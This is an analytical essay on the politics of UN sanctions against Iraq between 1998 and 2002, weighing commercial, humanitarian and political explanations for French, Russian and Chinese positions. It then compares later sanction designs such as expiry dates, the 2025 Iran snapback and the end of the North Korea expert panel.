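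UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Iraq in February with the support of the whole Council, and he and Aziz signed a memorandum. A special group of UNSCOM experts and diplomats, led by a commissioner whom Annan would appoint, would inspect the eight sites and could return to them repeatedly. Iraq reaffirmed UNSCOM's right of access to all sites, and UNSCOM was to respect Iraq's sovereignty, security and dignity.

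Resolution 1154, of 2 March, endorsed the memorandum and warned Iraq not to violate it. France and most other members insisted on ruling out "automaticity", the idea that an Iraqi violation would in itself authorise an attack. The Council would have to decide again before anyone used force, and France, Russia or China could veto that decision, just as the United States could veto an end to the embargo. The day after the vote, the French envoy returned to Baghdad to urge Iraq to carry out the memorandum in full, but Iraq also knew that France had worked to remove the threat of automatic force.

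This protection failed in practice. Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM in August and backed down in November under threat of attack. On 16 December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without another resolution, while the Council was informally discussing the inspectors' latest reports.

China condemned the bombing as a violation of the UN Charter. France was milder, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Dejammet deplored the "chain of events" that had led to the strikes and their human consequences, but regretted that Iraq's leaders had not cooperated fully. Some elected members were blunter, including Sweden, whose representative complained that the Council faced a "fait accompli". Kenya's ambassador, Njuguna Mahugu, said that the inspectors' reports did not show a total lack of cooperation, and that the attack had deprived the Council of the chance to study them and decide together.

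The Council could not have condemned the attack, because the United States or Britain would have vetoed the resolution. France, Russia and China could block Council authorization for a war, but they could not stop the United States and Britain from fighting without it.

The attack also ended the inspections. The Swedish representative predicted that the attack would not help to restart them, and a year later Iraq had still not let UN weapons inspectors return.

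### The negotiations of 1999

France made the first proposal to end the impasse, in January 1999. Its UN ambassador, Alain Dejammet, later told the Council that France's priority had been a "long-term presence on the ground of professional inspectors" to keep Iraq from arming itself, combined with sanctions that did not punish the population. The plan emphasized preventing new weapons, which inspectors could do even if they never established what had happened to all the old ones.

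In the spring members circulated three rival drafts, one of them sponsored by the Netherlands among others. Around the middle of the year the Council handed the problem to the five permanent members, because it thought only they could reach a compromise that would hold. They were still arguing in November, when the Oil-for-Food Programme came up for renewal. Britain and the United States saw a chance to hurry the talks along by renewing it for much less than the usual six months:

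- 19 November: The Council extends the Programme by two weeks, to 4 December. All fifteen members vote in favour, according to the United Nations (1999).
- 24 November: Iraq stops exporting oil under the Programme in protest.
- 3 December: The Council extends the Programme by one more week. Russia, China and Malaysia abstain, and France does not vote.
- 10 December: The Council extends the Programme by 180 days, again unanimously.
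- 17 December: The Council adopts resolution 1284.

The United States proposed the one-week extension. Its representative, Peter Burleigh, said the comprehensive resolution on Iraq had to be in place before the Council considered a full renewal. Peter van Walsum of the Netherlands supported him because a short extension kept up the pressure on the permanent members (UN Security Council, *4077th Meeting*, 1999).

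Before the vote, Dejammet had objected that nobody could process an oil contract in seven days. He said the draft could not achieve its stated purpose and that members were being asked to vote on it for a reason unrelated to Iraqi civilians. In Reuters' *Iraq Vote Discredits United Nations* (1999), the French foreign ministry said that selling the oil took at least two weeks and that buying and distributing the goods took another week, so any extension of less than three weeks would block relief.

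Burleigh said that supplies were still arriving in Iraq every day. This did not refute the French argument, because Iraq had paid for those goods with earlier oil sales and an interruption would affect later deliveries. But Iraq had stopped its own exports over a week before the vote, so the one-week limit could not have held back oil that Iraq was refusing to sell.

Two weeks earlier, Russia had proposed a different renewal that would have removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales, allowed more spare parts for the oil industry, simplified the review of contracts and dealt with the ban on flights to Baghdad. Much of this came from the Council's humanitarian panel. Russia's representative, Gennadi Gatilov, complained that the sponsors had ignored it and had rejected a French request for a slightly longer extension that would have kept the oil flowing. Qin said that nobody should use relief for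 civilians as a tool of political pressure. He said the deadlock went back to the bombing of the previous December, and quoted a Chinese saying that whoever tied the knot should undo it.

France's refusal to vote had the same legal effect as an abstention, because the draft had eleven votes and needed nine. A veto would have ended the Programme within a day and made France responsible for stopping food and medicine. Malaysia's ambassador, Hasmy Agam, was in a similar position and said he would have voted against the draft if it had not involved humanitarian aid. Van Walsum thought refusing to vote might become a useful way for permanent members to express strong disapproval without a veto. He said an elected member could not risk it, because it could never explain itself to the countries that had elected it.

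The pressure had a mixed result. On 10 December the Council renewed the Programme for the usual 180 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq "Oil-for-Food" Programme for 180 Days* (1999). The permanent members had not yet agreed on the comprehensive resolution, so the United States had dropped the condition Burleigh stated a week earlier. But that resolution came to a vote only seven days later.

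Iraq was putting pressure on France too. Babel, a newspaper owned by Saddam's son Uday, declared that if France voted for the new resolution, Iraq should break off relations and tell French oil companies to leave. France, Russia, China and Malaysia all abstained on 17 December. Abstaining suited France because it avoided voting for the resolution without blocking a text that Washington and London wanted. The threat may not have influenced France's vote, since France had openly objected to the text for months.

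Dejammet's main objection was that Iraq would have to readmit inspectors without knowing what financial and trade controls it would face once the Council suspended the sanctions. He also thought it unclear how the Council would decide that Iraq had earned a suspension. Burleigh's speech gave him some reason to worry. Burleigh said that if Iraq completed the remaining disarmament tasks, the Council, "including the United States", could decide whether to recognise this by suspending the sanctions. Washington could therefore veto the initial suspension as well as any later renewal. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Burleigh thought Iraqi compliance "highly unlikely" while Saddam was in power.

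Iraq had rejected resolution 1284 before the vote. Van Walsum observed that Iraq would apparently cooperate only if the Council first lifted the sanctions without conditions, and that no member had shown any readiness to do so. France, Russia and China wanted easier and clearer terms than the resolution's, but they did not accept Iraq's. Still, Iraq could refuse to admit UNMOVIC knowing that three permanent members had not supported the resolution, whereas in November 1997 it had faced a unanimous Council over the American inspectors.

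Six months later France and Britain jointly proposed the next renewal of Oil-for-Food, and every member voted for it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq "Oil-for-Food" Programme for Further 180 Days* (2000). The five permanent members could still cooperate on relief despite the dispute, because they had to reach an agreement before the Programme expired.

### Smart sanctions and the Russian veto threat

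In 2001 George W. Bush's new administration took up the idea of smart sanctions. Under a British and American draft, Iraq could import civilian goods freely, and the Council would review only items on a list of goods with possible military uses. In return, Iraq's neighbours would tighten their borders against oil smuggling, which gave Saddam money outside the UN's control.

The plan would have addressed much of the humanitarian complaint against the sanctions, but Iraq opposed it and halted its oil exports on 4 June. Iraq had become a more valuable customer since the Programme began. Its oil revenue had risen from $4 billion in 1997 to $18 billion in 2000, according to *Iraq Uses Its Buying Power As Leverage* (Lynch, 2001). Iraq threatened to retaliate against Turkey and Jordan if they helped enforce the plan. Jordan's prime minister warned Annan that cooperating might endanger his country's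 stability, and Syria's president refused to let UN inspectors into his country.

France and China accepted the list only after getting it shortened considerably, partly so that their companies could sell computers and telecommunications equipment to Iraq without the Council's approval. Russia rejected the list. In late June its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned that Russia would veto the resolution because it threatened Russian trade with Iraq.

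On 2 July Britain and the United States shelved the plan and settled for a five-month extension of the existing Programme. They never put their draft to a vote. Russia had stopped it without casting a veto, so the Council's voting records understate Russia's resistance.

It is unclear what China received for its agreement. Washington had reportedly just released more than $80 million of blocked Chinese contracts, but on 3 July Lynch still counted more than $80 million as pending. Either the release had not yet taken effect, or Chinese companies had at least that much in other contracts awaiting approval.

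Two British officials later gave the Iraq Inquiry different explanations of Russia's position. Sir John Sawers testified in December 2009 that senior Russians had told the British that "the real reason" was concern about "their commercial position in Iraq". He understood that Iraq had threatened to cut off all of Russia's contracts if Russia agreed to change the sanctions, and said the Russians had been "fairly open with us about that".

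Sir Jeremy Greenstock, a former British ambassador to the UN, said that the Russians did not want to help a new American administration recast the sanctions without clear steps for Iraq to get out of them. He thought they considered the plan one-sided, whereas resolution 1284 had at least been comprehensive. Russia had not voted for resolution 1284, but it did contain a procedure for suspending the sanctions.

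Sawers was recalling private conversations from eight years earlier, and his government had wanted the plan to succeed, so his testimony alone would not be strong evidence. Ivanov's public warning makes it much more believable, because he gave the same reason at the time and had no obvious motive to invent it. Greenstock's account could still explain part of Russia's resistance. Russia had long complained that Iraq could not see an end to the sanctions, and a plan that made them more bearable for civilians might have kept them in place longer. But Russia had itself asked for a simpler review of civilian contracts in November 1999, and in 2001 it blocked a plan that would have exempted most of them from review.

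Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, told the inquiry in 2010 that Russia's resistance in 2001 had also worried the British because it weakened support in Washington for working through the Council. The United States was offering to ease the sanctions and still could not get agreement, which gave "a lot of ammunition" to Americans who already thought the UN was useless. By the time Ross spoke, the invasion had made this loss of patience look more important than it may have seemed in 2001.

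According to Greenstock, Russia again refused to agree in November 2001. In May 2002 it finally let the Council adopt resolution 1409, which freed most civilian goods from the 661 Committee's review. Britain and the United States had withdrawn their first attempt at such a resolution ten months earlier.

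## Testing the commercial, humanitarian and political explanations

France, Russia and China abstained together on the most contested resolutions, but they may have had different reasons. Their motives are easier to tell apart in cases where money, concern for civilians and rivalry with Washington would each have led a government to act differently.

### What each explanation predicts

The commercial explanation is that the three opposed the sanctions to win business in Iraq or recover old debts. The humanitarian explanation is that they wanted to stop harm to Iraqi civilians. The political explanation is that they objected to how the United States used sanctions and force, or wanted more influence for themselves. A government could have had all three motives, but each would predict different behaviour if it were the only one:

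| Question | Commercial | Humanitarian | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did opposition begin? | When business came into prospect | When evidence of civilian harm appeared | When Iraq seemed close to meeting its obligations, or relations with Washington worsened |
| Which other countries abstained? | Those with claims on Iraq or interested oil companies | Any, whatever their stake | Those wary of American power |
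| Did Russia back the 2001 reform? | No, if Iraq threatened its trade | Yes | No, if the reform would make open-ended sanctions easier to maintain |
| Did France accept lost trade? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the three take similar stands over Kosovo, where little oil was involved? | Not necessarily | Depends on which policy they thought would protect civilians | Yes, against force without the Council's permission |

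### The claim that Iraq was buying vetoes

The Yale economist William Nordhaus made a well-known version of the commercial case in *The Economic Consequences of a War with Iraq*, published in December 2002. He wrote that Iraq had negotiated $40 billion of contracts with Russia, China and France for about 5 million barrels a day of new capacity. He called the terms "extremely favorable" and thought Iraq was probably more interested in gaining "Security Council vetoes or foot-dragging" than in pumping more oil.

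The Los Angeles Times' *Key to France, Russia Position on Iraq* repeated his claim but left out "probably" and "foot-dragging". These omissions made the claim more certain but less accurate, because France, Russia and China delayed several resolutions on Iraq between 1996 and 2002 but vetoed none.

Nordhaus's figures are also doubtful. France had no signed contract. In 1997 the Washington Institute gave expected output for eight fields, totalling 2.5 million barrels a day. Adding a French diplomat's estimate for Majnoon brings the total to 3.4 million, well short of 5 million. Some of those fields were also under discussion with companies from other countries. *All Players Gained From 'Oil-for-Food'* (Farley 2005) puts the value of an agreement with Russia alone at $40 billion.

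But another of Nordhaus's estimates supports his view of Iraq's motives. He expected OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, to limit Iraq to at most 3.5 million barrels a day after a war, and Iraq could already produce 2.8 to 3 million. It therefore had room for at most 700,000 barrels a day of new production in the near future, about a seventh of what he thought it had promised. If Iraq had wanted only to produce oil, it would have had little reason to promise so much.

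This is evidence about what Iraq wanted from the contracts. Whether it got what it wanted depends on how the three governments behaved.

### Dissent before the contracts

France, Russia and China broke publicly with Washington over the sanctions in March 1994, three years before Lukoil and China's state companies signed their contracts. Farley found that countries' positions were well established before Iraq began trying to bribe individuals. Of the commercial motives, only the hope of future business could have started the dispute.

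For France, even that hope does not fully explain the timing. Total had been discussing Nahr Umar since May 1991, almost three years before the public split in March 1994. By then, Iraq's behaviour towards the inspectors had changed. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring of its weapons industry after refusing for two years. This fits France's argument that Iraq deserved some recognition for what it had done.

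Timing is less useful for separating the explanations for Russia and China. In 1993, Moscow and Baghdad agreed to honour their Cold War contracts, China became a net importer of oil, and Iraq accepted monitoring. Either commercial interests or Iraq's disarmament could therefore have changed the two countries' positions.

The humanitarian explanation fits the dates worst, because the UN reported terrible conditions in 1991 and the first estimate of half a million child deaths appeared in 1995, before the three countries turned against sanctions. But concern could have grown gradually in response to Iraqi publicity. Samuel Helfont, a historian who has worked in the Iraqi archives, describes in *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) how Saddam's government publicised Iraqi suffering "in cinematic detail" to divide the United States from its partners.

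### Which other countries abstained

Kenya abstained with France, Russia and China in October 1997 on the resolution that threatened a travel ban, and Malaysia abstained with them in December 1999 on the resolution that created UNMOVIC. Kenya is the better evidence that a country could side with the three without a large stake in Iraq, because the Washington Institute's 1997 list of foreign interests there includes no Kenyan companies or debts, while Malaysia's state oil company, Petronas, had discussed two Iraqi oil areas.

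Egypt, which also abstained in 1997, is not on the list either, but it later became one of Iraq's main suppliers. By 2001 it ranked ahead of France in contracts under the Oil-for-Food Programme, according to Beltran.

The same list makes a rough test possible for the whole Council. The table counts a member as interested if one of its companies had at least contacted Iraq about its oil fields, and combines the votes of October 1997 and December 1999:

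| Council members | Votes | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| France, Russia and China | 6 | 6 |
| Other members with interested oil companies | 9 | 1 |
| Members without interested oil companies | 15 | 2 |

The nine votes in the second row are two each from the United States and Britain and one each from Japan, South Korea, Canada, the Netherlands and Malaysia. Leaving aside France, Russia and China, countries with an interest in Iraqi oil abstained 11 percent of the time and the others 13 percent. There are far too few votes for a reliable statistical result, but there is no sign in them that such an interest was enough to turn a government against the sanctions.

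In 1997 Dutch companies held contracts for 14.4 million barrels of Iraqi oil, more than French companies did, and Shell was discussing the Ratawi field. Yet the Dutch ambassador supported the American tactic of pressing the Council with short extensions of the Oil-for-Food Programme. Japan voted to threaten Iraq with the travel ban even though Iraq owed it $3 billion.

Italy's votes would have been a good test of the commercial explanation, but Italy had no seat on the Security Council from 1997 to 2002. The Washington Institute put Iraq's debt to Italy at $10.8 billion, more than the debts to Russia and France in the same table combined, and an Italian company, Agip, was negotiating over the Nasiriyah field. The debt figure comes from a single compilation of press reports, which probably understated what Iraq owed Russia.

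Opposition to the sanctions extended beyond the countries that abstained. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, a former British ambassador to the UN, told the Iraq Inquiry that in 2001 many developing countries on the Council sided with Russia, France and China. There was also a legal argument against indefinite sanctions that did not depend on commercial interests. MERIP's *Legalism and Realism in the Gulf* (1998) called it "legally untenable" for Washington to insist on sanctions while Saddam ruled.

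These comparisons are evidence against the idea that any commercial interest, however small, was enough to turn a Council member against sanctions. They cannot rule out that very large or exclusive stakes led France, Russia and China to oppose them, because no other Council member had been promised oil fields on the same scale.

### Russia and the reform of 2001

Russia's threat to veto smart sanctions in 2001 is hard to reconcile with concern for Iraqi civilians, because the plan would have lifted restrictions on most civilian trade.

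Three weeks after Britain and the United States shelved the plan, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, judged that Russia had resisted because it believed the new rules would severely damage its trade with Iraq (*Iraq: Continuing Erosion of Sanctions*, 2001). Russian officials claimed that Russia would lose more than $1 billion in a year if Iraq prolonged its suspension of oil sales under the Programme. The committee also pointed to Iraq's debt and to a group in the Russian parliament with close ties to oil companies. It expected "economic self-interest" to continue to dominate Russian policy towards Baghdad.

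Russia had reason to take the threat seriously, because Iraq had already stopped its legal oil sales twice that year. Saddam could afford to stop them again. The committee expected him to earn more than $3 billion in 2001 from smuggling, surcharges and other trade outside the UN's control, up from $1.8 billion the year before.

This assessment agrees with Sir John Sawers's later testimony that Russia's real concern was its commercial position. The two sources are not fully independent, since both came from the British government and may have drawn on the same conversations. But the committee wrote in secret in 2001, before the invasion, so hindsight cannot have influenced its assessment. The released text is missing some passages, including one of the four points it listed about Russia.

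Russian diplomats gave a political reason. One who had served on the 661 Committee for years told Farley that Moscow wanted to give Iraq "a light at the end of the tunnel", while Washington wanted "regime change or nothing". The argument had some basis. A later British assessment, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, found that Iraq feared the reform would make sanctions "politically sustainable indefinitely".

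That motive alone does not easily explain Russia's next decisions. In November 2001 Russia accepted resolution 1382, which prepared the way for the new list of controlled goods. In return it received only "ill-defined assurances" that the Council would clarify how Iraq could get the sanctions suspended, and the British considered this a defeat for Iraq. In May 2002 Russia let the reform take effect. It should have held out for more if its overriding aim was a clear end to the sanctions. The same is true if that aim was trade with Iraq, because Iraq still opposed the plan.

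A wish for good relations with Washington would explain why Russia gave way. In September 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that Russia wanted good relations but still opposed an attack on Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, late July to 14 September 2002*.

### The intelligence assessment of September 2002

That assessment, *Iraqi Trade: A Tool of Influence*, contains the strongest evidence for a commercial explanation of Russian policy. It judged that Iraq used trade to reach strategic goals, and that the removal in 1999 of the limit on its oil sales had greatly increased its power to reward friends. Russia expected to earn $2.5 billion from contracts under the Programme in 2002. Iraqi bribes had helped to build "an influential pro-Iraqi lobby in Russia".

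The committee thought Russia was the dominant partner in its relationship with Iraq and had the greater leverage. It noted that the Russian government had resisted Iraqi pressure to join in illegal trade. Moscow was also growing irritated with Iraq for keeping the inspectors out.

The assessment also complicates the usual commercial argument. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the committee as writing that Russia already had "a privileged commercial position" under the existing sanctions, while a government that replaced Saddam might not honour the contracts that Russia could carry out only after sanctions ended. Russian exporters' interests would therefore explain resistance to new trade rules better than they explain a campaign to end the embargo.

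The committee badly misjudged Iraq's weapons that same month, which is a reason to be cautious about its other conclusions. But contracts under the Programme passed through the UN, so Britain had much better information about Russian trade than about hidden weapons.

### What France gave up

Marcel and Beltran both concluded that trade did not determine French policy. French companies lost contracts after France backed smart sanctions in 2001, which supports that conclusion. France's decision fits the humanitarian and political explanations, but it fits the commercial one only if France expected to gain more elsewhere.

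The loss is weaker evidence than it appears, because France had less to protect in 2001 than it had a few years earlier. Iraq had begun to develop Majnoon by itself, and Total no longer bought oil directly from Baghdad. The French government was therefore not risking a secure claim to two giant oil fields by keeping its policy.

During the same period France and Russia resisted British and American attempts to change how the UN priced Iraqi oil so that buyers would have too little profit to pay Iraq's illegal surcharge. According to Farley, the 661 Committee argued over the change for eleven months, in more than forty meetings. France and Russia argued that it would reduce oil sales and leave less money for relief. When Britain and the United States forced the change through in October 2001, the surcharges fell, but wary traders did buy less oil. The French argument was therefore reasonable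 on humanitarian grounds, even though it also protected Saddam's illegal income. French oil companies had little to gain from it if they were no longer buying directly from Iraq.

Beltran attributes French policy to three principles: stability in the Middle East, the authority of the Security Council, and protection for Iraqi civilians. France's support for smart sanctions fits all three. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir John Holmes, the British ambassador in Paris, reported that President Jacques Chirac had consistently disagreed with Britain over the sanctions and had acted from personal conviction. Holmes had no obvious reason to flatter Chirac. But Chirac became president only in May 1995, so his convictions cannot explain the position France had taken in 1994.

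### Kosovo

NATO's war against Yugoslavia in 1999 separated France from Russia and China. The UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and on 26 March it voted on a Russian-backed resolution demanding that the bombing stop. Russia and China voted for the resolution, which failed by three votes to twelve. France, whose aircraft were taking part in the campaign, voted against it.

Russia and China opposed American-led force that the Council had not authorized in a place where they had no oil contracts to protect. This is good evidence that their objections to the bombing of Iraq had a political source. According to Musings on Iraq (2023), a review of Helfont's later book on Iraqi foreign policy, disputes over the Balkans and NATO expansion helped turn countries like Russia against the United States. Helfont argues that Iraq mattered just as much. If he is right, the dispute over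 Iraq helped cause Russia's wider hostility to Washington as well as resulting from it.

France's vote is a problem for Beltran's account. He wrote that Paris considered the Security Council the only body entitled to authorise force, but France went to war in Kosovo without seeking the Council's approval, so respect for the Council cannot have been an absolute rule. The absence of oil could explain why France behaved differently there, but so could its NATO membership, the closeness of the war, or the belief that bombing would protect Kosovo's civilians. The comparison therefore does not establish that France was protecting its oil interests in Iraq.

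Kosovo is only a partial test because the vote was about bombing. A country can oppose unauthorised air strikes and still support a trade embargo, and China had voted for the one on Iraq.

### Stakes that cause a policy and stakes that reward one

Iraq chose many of its trading partners for their politics, so trade with Iraq would be correlated with opposition to the sanctions even if the trade changed nobody's mind.

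Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries oppose the sanctions for reasons of their own and 80 do not. Iraq gives contracts to 15 of the 20 opponents and to 8 of the other 80. The result is:

| | Oppose sanctions | Do not oppose them | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with contracts | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Countries without contracts | 5 | 72 | 6% |

In this example, countries with contracts are ten times as likely to oppose the sanctions, even though the contracts had no effect on policy. Someone who looked only at Iraq's trade in 2000 could easily conclude that business had turned Russia, France and China against the sanctions. Economists call this problem reverse causation, because what looks like the cause is really the result.

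One way to test the commercial explanation is to look at stakes that Iraq could not have handed out as rewards. Its foreign debts are the best example, since most dated from before the sanctions. Countries that were owed money did not consistently favour easing the sanctions. Russia and France did, while Japan, Britain and the United States, which were also creditors, supported tougher measures. The debts are still an imperfect test, because many came from arms sales in the 1980s, and a country that had armed Iraq then may have had political reasons to stay close to it later.

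Contracts that Iraq awarded to countries already friendly to it could still give them a reason to stay friendly. In 2001 Iraq threatened Russian trade, and Russia temporarily blocked the sanctions reform. France faced the same kind of pressure but supported the reform. The trade may have begun as a reward in both cases, but it affected Russia's behaviour more than France's.

According to the British assessment of September 2002, Moscow saw its political importance to Iraq as a way to extract economic benefits. If so, Russia sometimes took a position partly to win contracts it did not yet have, so neither the policy nor the trade simply came first.

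### A judgement for each country

The surviving Iraqi documents may make bribery look more important than it was. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the archives of Iraq's intelligence service and the ruling Ba'th Party survived the 2003 war, but those of its foreign ministry did not. Historians can therefore see a great deal of Iraq's secret effort to win influence but much less of its ordinary diplomacy. To learn why the three governments turned against sanctions, historians would need those governments' own records.

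Commercial interests were very probably the deciding reason Russia resisted smart sanctions in 2001. Ivanov's public warning, the British intelligence assessment and Sawers's testimony all support this explanation, and the humanitarian one fails for that episode. The commercial case is only moderately strong for the years before 2001. Russia had large claims on Iraq, but it also opposed Washington over Kosovo, where it had no such claims, and would probably have disputed American policy on Iraq even without contracts there. Russian papers from June 2001 could change the judgement about that year if they showed that Moscow had decided to block the plan before Iraq threatened Russian trade. Papers from 1993 and 1994 could strengthen the commercial case for the earlier years if they showed that ministers chose to break with Washington to recover the debt or secure West Qurna.

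Political motives explain French policy best, especially France's wish for influence in the Arab world and its belief that isolating Iraq would fail. Humanitarian concern probably had a real effect too, since France accepted lost trade to support a plan that eased conditions for civilians. Commerce was probably a secondary motive in the mid-1990s, when Elf and Total still expected to get the Majnoon and Nahr Umar oil fields, and a weak one by 2001. The strongest evidence against this view would be a French government document from the mid-1990s that offered Iraq support in the Security Council in exchange for either field. Records showing that ministers ignored the companies' requests would further weaken the commercial explanation.

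The political explanation is strongest for China, which opposed unauthorised force in both Iraq and Kosovo and had only one small oil field under contract. Commerce probably had little to do with China's opposition to the embargo, but it may have helped persuade China to accept smart sanctions in 2001, when Washington reportedly released blocked Chinese contracts. Chinese diplomats raised concern for Iraqi civilians, but there is hardly any evidence that it changed a Chinese decision. American and Chinese records of the 2001 talks could show whether Washington offered to release the contracts in return for China's support. Evidence that Chinese leaders tied their votes to access to larger fields such as Halfaya would change this assessment more, but nothing now public suggests that they did.

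## How later Security Council sanctions handled the same problem

The reverse veto kept France, Russia and China from ending the embargo on Iraq. In 2000 the Council began to give sanctions expiry dates, which let a single permanent member end them by vetoing their renewal. In 2015 it adopted a different mechanism for Iran, the "snapback", which allowed old sanctions to return without a new decision to impose them. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result.

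### Expiry dates from 2000

The Council first gave sanctions an end date on 17 May 2000, five months after it adopted resolution 1284 on Iraq. War had just resumed between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1298 (2000)* banned arms sales to both countries. The ban was to last one year, according to Arms Control Today, and the Council could reinstate it if the two countries did not stop fighting and return to peace talks. They agreed to a ceasefire in June and signed a peace agreement in December, so the Council had little reason to quarrel over a renewal. Several countries with earlier arms contracts in the region stood to benefit once the embargo ended.

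China had stressed the argument for such limits in December 1999, when its ambassador asked why Iraq would cooperate if it could see no end to the sanctions. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002), whose subtitle includes the words "Never again!", linked the Council's new practice to the experience with Iraq.

An expiry date gives the target a reason to hope for relief, but the target can also simply wait for that date. Suppose every renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, regardless of earlier votes. Sanctions renewed once a year would then have a 28 percent chance (0.9^12) of surviving twelve renewals, about as many as the embargo on Iraq would have needed. With a renewal every six months, they would have to survive 25, and the chance would fall to 7 percent. Real votes are not independent, but even sanctions with strong support are more likely to lapse if they have to pass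 many votes.

Supporters of the sanctions therefore have to bargain before each renewal, which the United States never had to do to keep the embargo on Iraq. In 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali, and they ended. A renewal can also fail without a veto, since it needs nine votes. Before Pakistan replaced Japan on the Council in 2025, Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the United States and its allies might struggle to find nine votes for contentious sanctions unless they compromised more on the texts.

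### How the snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council endorsed it six days later in resolution 2231, which ended the earlier UN sanctions on Iran but allowed them to return through the following steps, as Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, describes them:

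1. A country in the deal that believes another is seriously failing to perform takes the complaint to a joint commission and a dispute process, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the country can notify the Security Council. This starts a period of thirty days.
3. During the first ten days, any Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
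4. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive decision.
5. If it does not pass within the thirty days, the old sanctions apply again. The United Nations (2025) lists seven earlier resolutions whose provisions would return in this way.

The vote in the fourth step is on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a permanent member can use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to stop their return. Russia and China accepted this when they voted for resolution 2231.

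The three designs differ mainly in what happens when the Council cannot agree:

| Design | Example | Result of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | Iraq, 1990 | Sanctions continue |
| Expiry date | Ethiopia and Eritrea, 2000 | Sanctions end |
| Snapback | Iran, 2015 | Relief continues until a party to the deal gives notice, then sanctions return |

Resolution 1284 had offered Iraq a suspension of sanctions that would lapse unless the Council kept renewing it. Iran's terms were better because its relief would continue unless a country complained. But under resolution 2231, that country only had to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", without proving its case to a neutral body. Iran's relief therefore depended on the judgement of individual governments, as Iraq's had depended on Washington's.

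The snapback was also due to expire, along with Resolution 2231, on 18 October 2025. A country therefore had to notify the Council by about 18 September for the thirty-day period to finish in time.

The United States tried to use the snapback procedure in 2020, two years after it left the Iran nuclear deal. Other Council members, including Britain and France, did not accept that it still had the right to do so. American diplomats asked Indonesia and then Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, to propose a resolution continuing the sanctions relief so that Washington could veto it, but both declined. Crisis Group wrote that the snapback did not strictly require such a vote, but some diplomats thought Washington wanted one to make the procedure look more legitimate.

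The attempt failed because the supposedly automatic procedure depended on other governments accepting that it had been validly started, and in 2020 most of them, including some of Washington's closest allies, did not accept this.

### The votes of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany had remained in the deal, which gave them a much stronger claim than the United States had in 2020. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 8 September South Korea, as Council president, introduced a resolution to continue the sanctions relief but delayed the vote because the Europeans and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were still negotiating with Iran, according to Security Council Report. Two days later the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume cooperation with inspectors.

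When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing the relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations. South Korea had introduced the resolution because, as president, it had to put the question to the Council whatever its own view.

Russia and China then proposed extending the sanctions relief by six months, which would have left more time for diplomacy. The proposal failed on 26 September by the same vote count, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. The thirty days ended the next day, and the Council's sanctions returned.

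Neither resolution failed because of a veto. Each received four votes when it needed nine, and the four vetoes that Security Council Report (2026) counted for 2025 concerned Gaza and Ukraine. The snapback still decided the outcome, as a comparison with an ordinary vote makes clear:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the relief (actual vote) | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, and sanctions return |
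| Impose the sanctions again (hypothetical, same division) | 9 | 4, including Russia and China | 2 | Vetoed, and relief continues |

The nine members that opposed relief had exactly enough votes to pass a new resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. The snapback worked as designed, because Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

### Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned

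Russia and China reject the legal basis of the European notification and the procedure that followed. In their view, all the UN's nuclear sanctions on Iran ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran International reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the UN that day that the resolution and the restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme had expired. He accused the United States of breaking international law by imposing its own sanctions.

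The procedural objection has some basis, because the deal put a dispute process before any notification to the Council. But the text of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. They were still parties to the deal, they gave notice before it ended, and the Council did not vote to continue the relief. Russia and China's proposal of 26 September is also hard to reconcile with their later position. If the notification had no legal effect, they had no need to prolong the relief before the thirty days ran out.

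No court or other body has settled the question in a way that both sides accept, so each government acts on its own reading. The disagreement matters most for countries that want to sell Iran the arms or missile technology that the sanctions forbid.

### The end of the North Korea panel

In March 2024 Russia weakened the UN's sanctions on North Korea without ending them. The sanctions, imposed over North Korea's nuclear weapons, had no expiry date, so Russia could not repeal them alone, just as it could not have lifted the embargo on Iraq alone. But the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions had to be renewed, and Russia vetoed the renewal. The veto ended fourteen years of UN monitoring.

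A panel of experts collects evidence on who is breaking sanctions and reports it to the Council. It cannot stop a shipment or punish a government, but it makes violations harder to deny. The panel's work had embarrassed Russia. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) says that the panel's last report, about 600 pages long, confirmed several violations Russia committed together with North Korea. The report also noted that Russia had stopped publishing its trade data in April 2022, which made the trade harder to measure. Kenyon is a strong critic of Moscow, but her account supports the view that Russia used its veto to end the panel's reporting on Russian violations.

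The United States, France, Germany, Britain and others later formed their own monitoring team. It can still publish evidence but cannot report for the whole Council, and Russia can more easily dismiss its findings as the work of hostile governments, as it could with UNSCOM's after the spying reports of 1999.

### Iran's missing monitors in 2026

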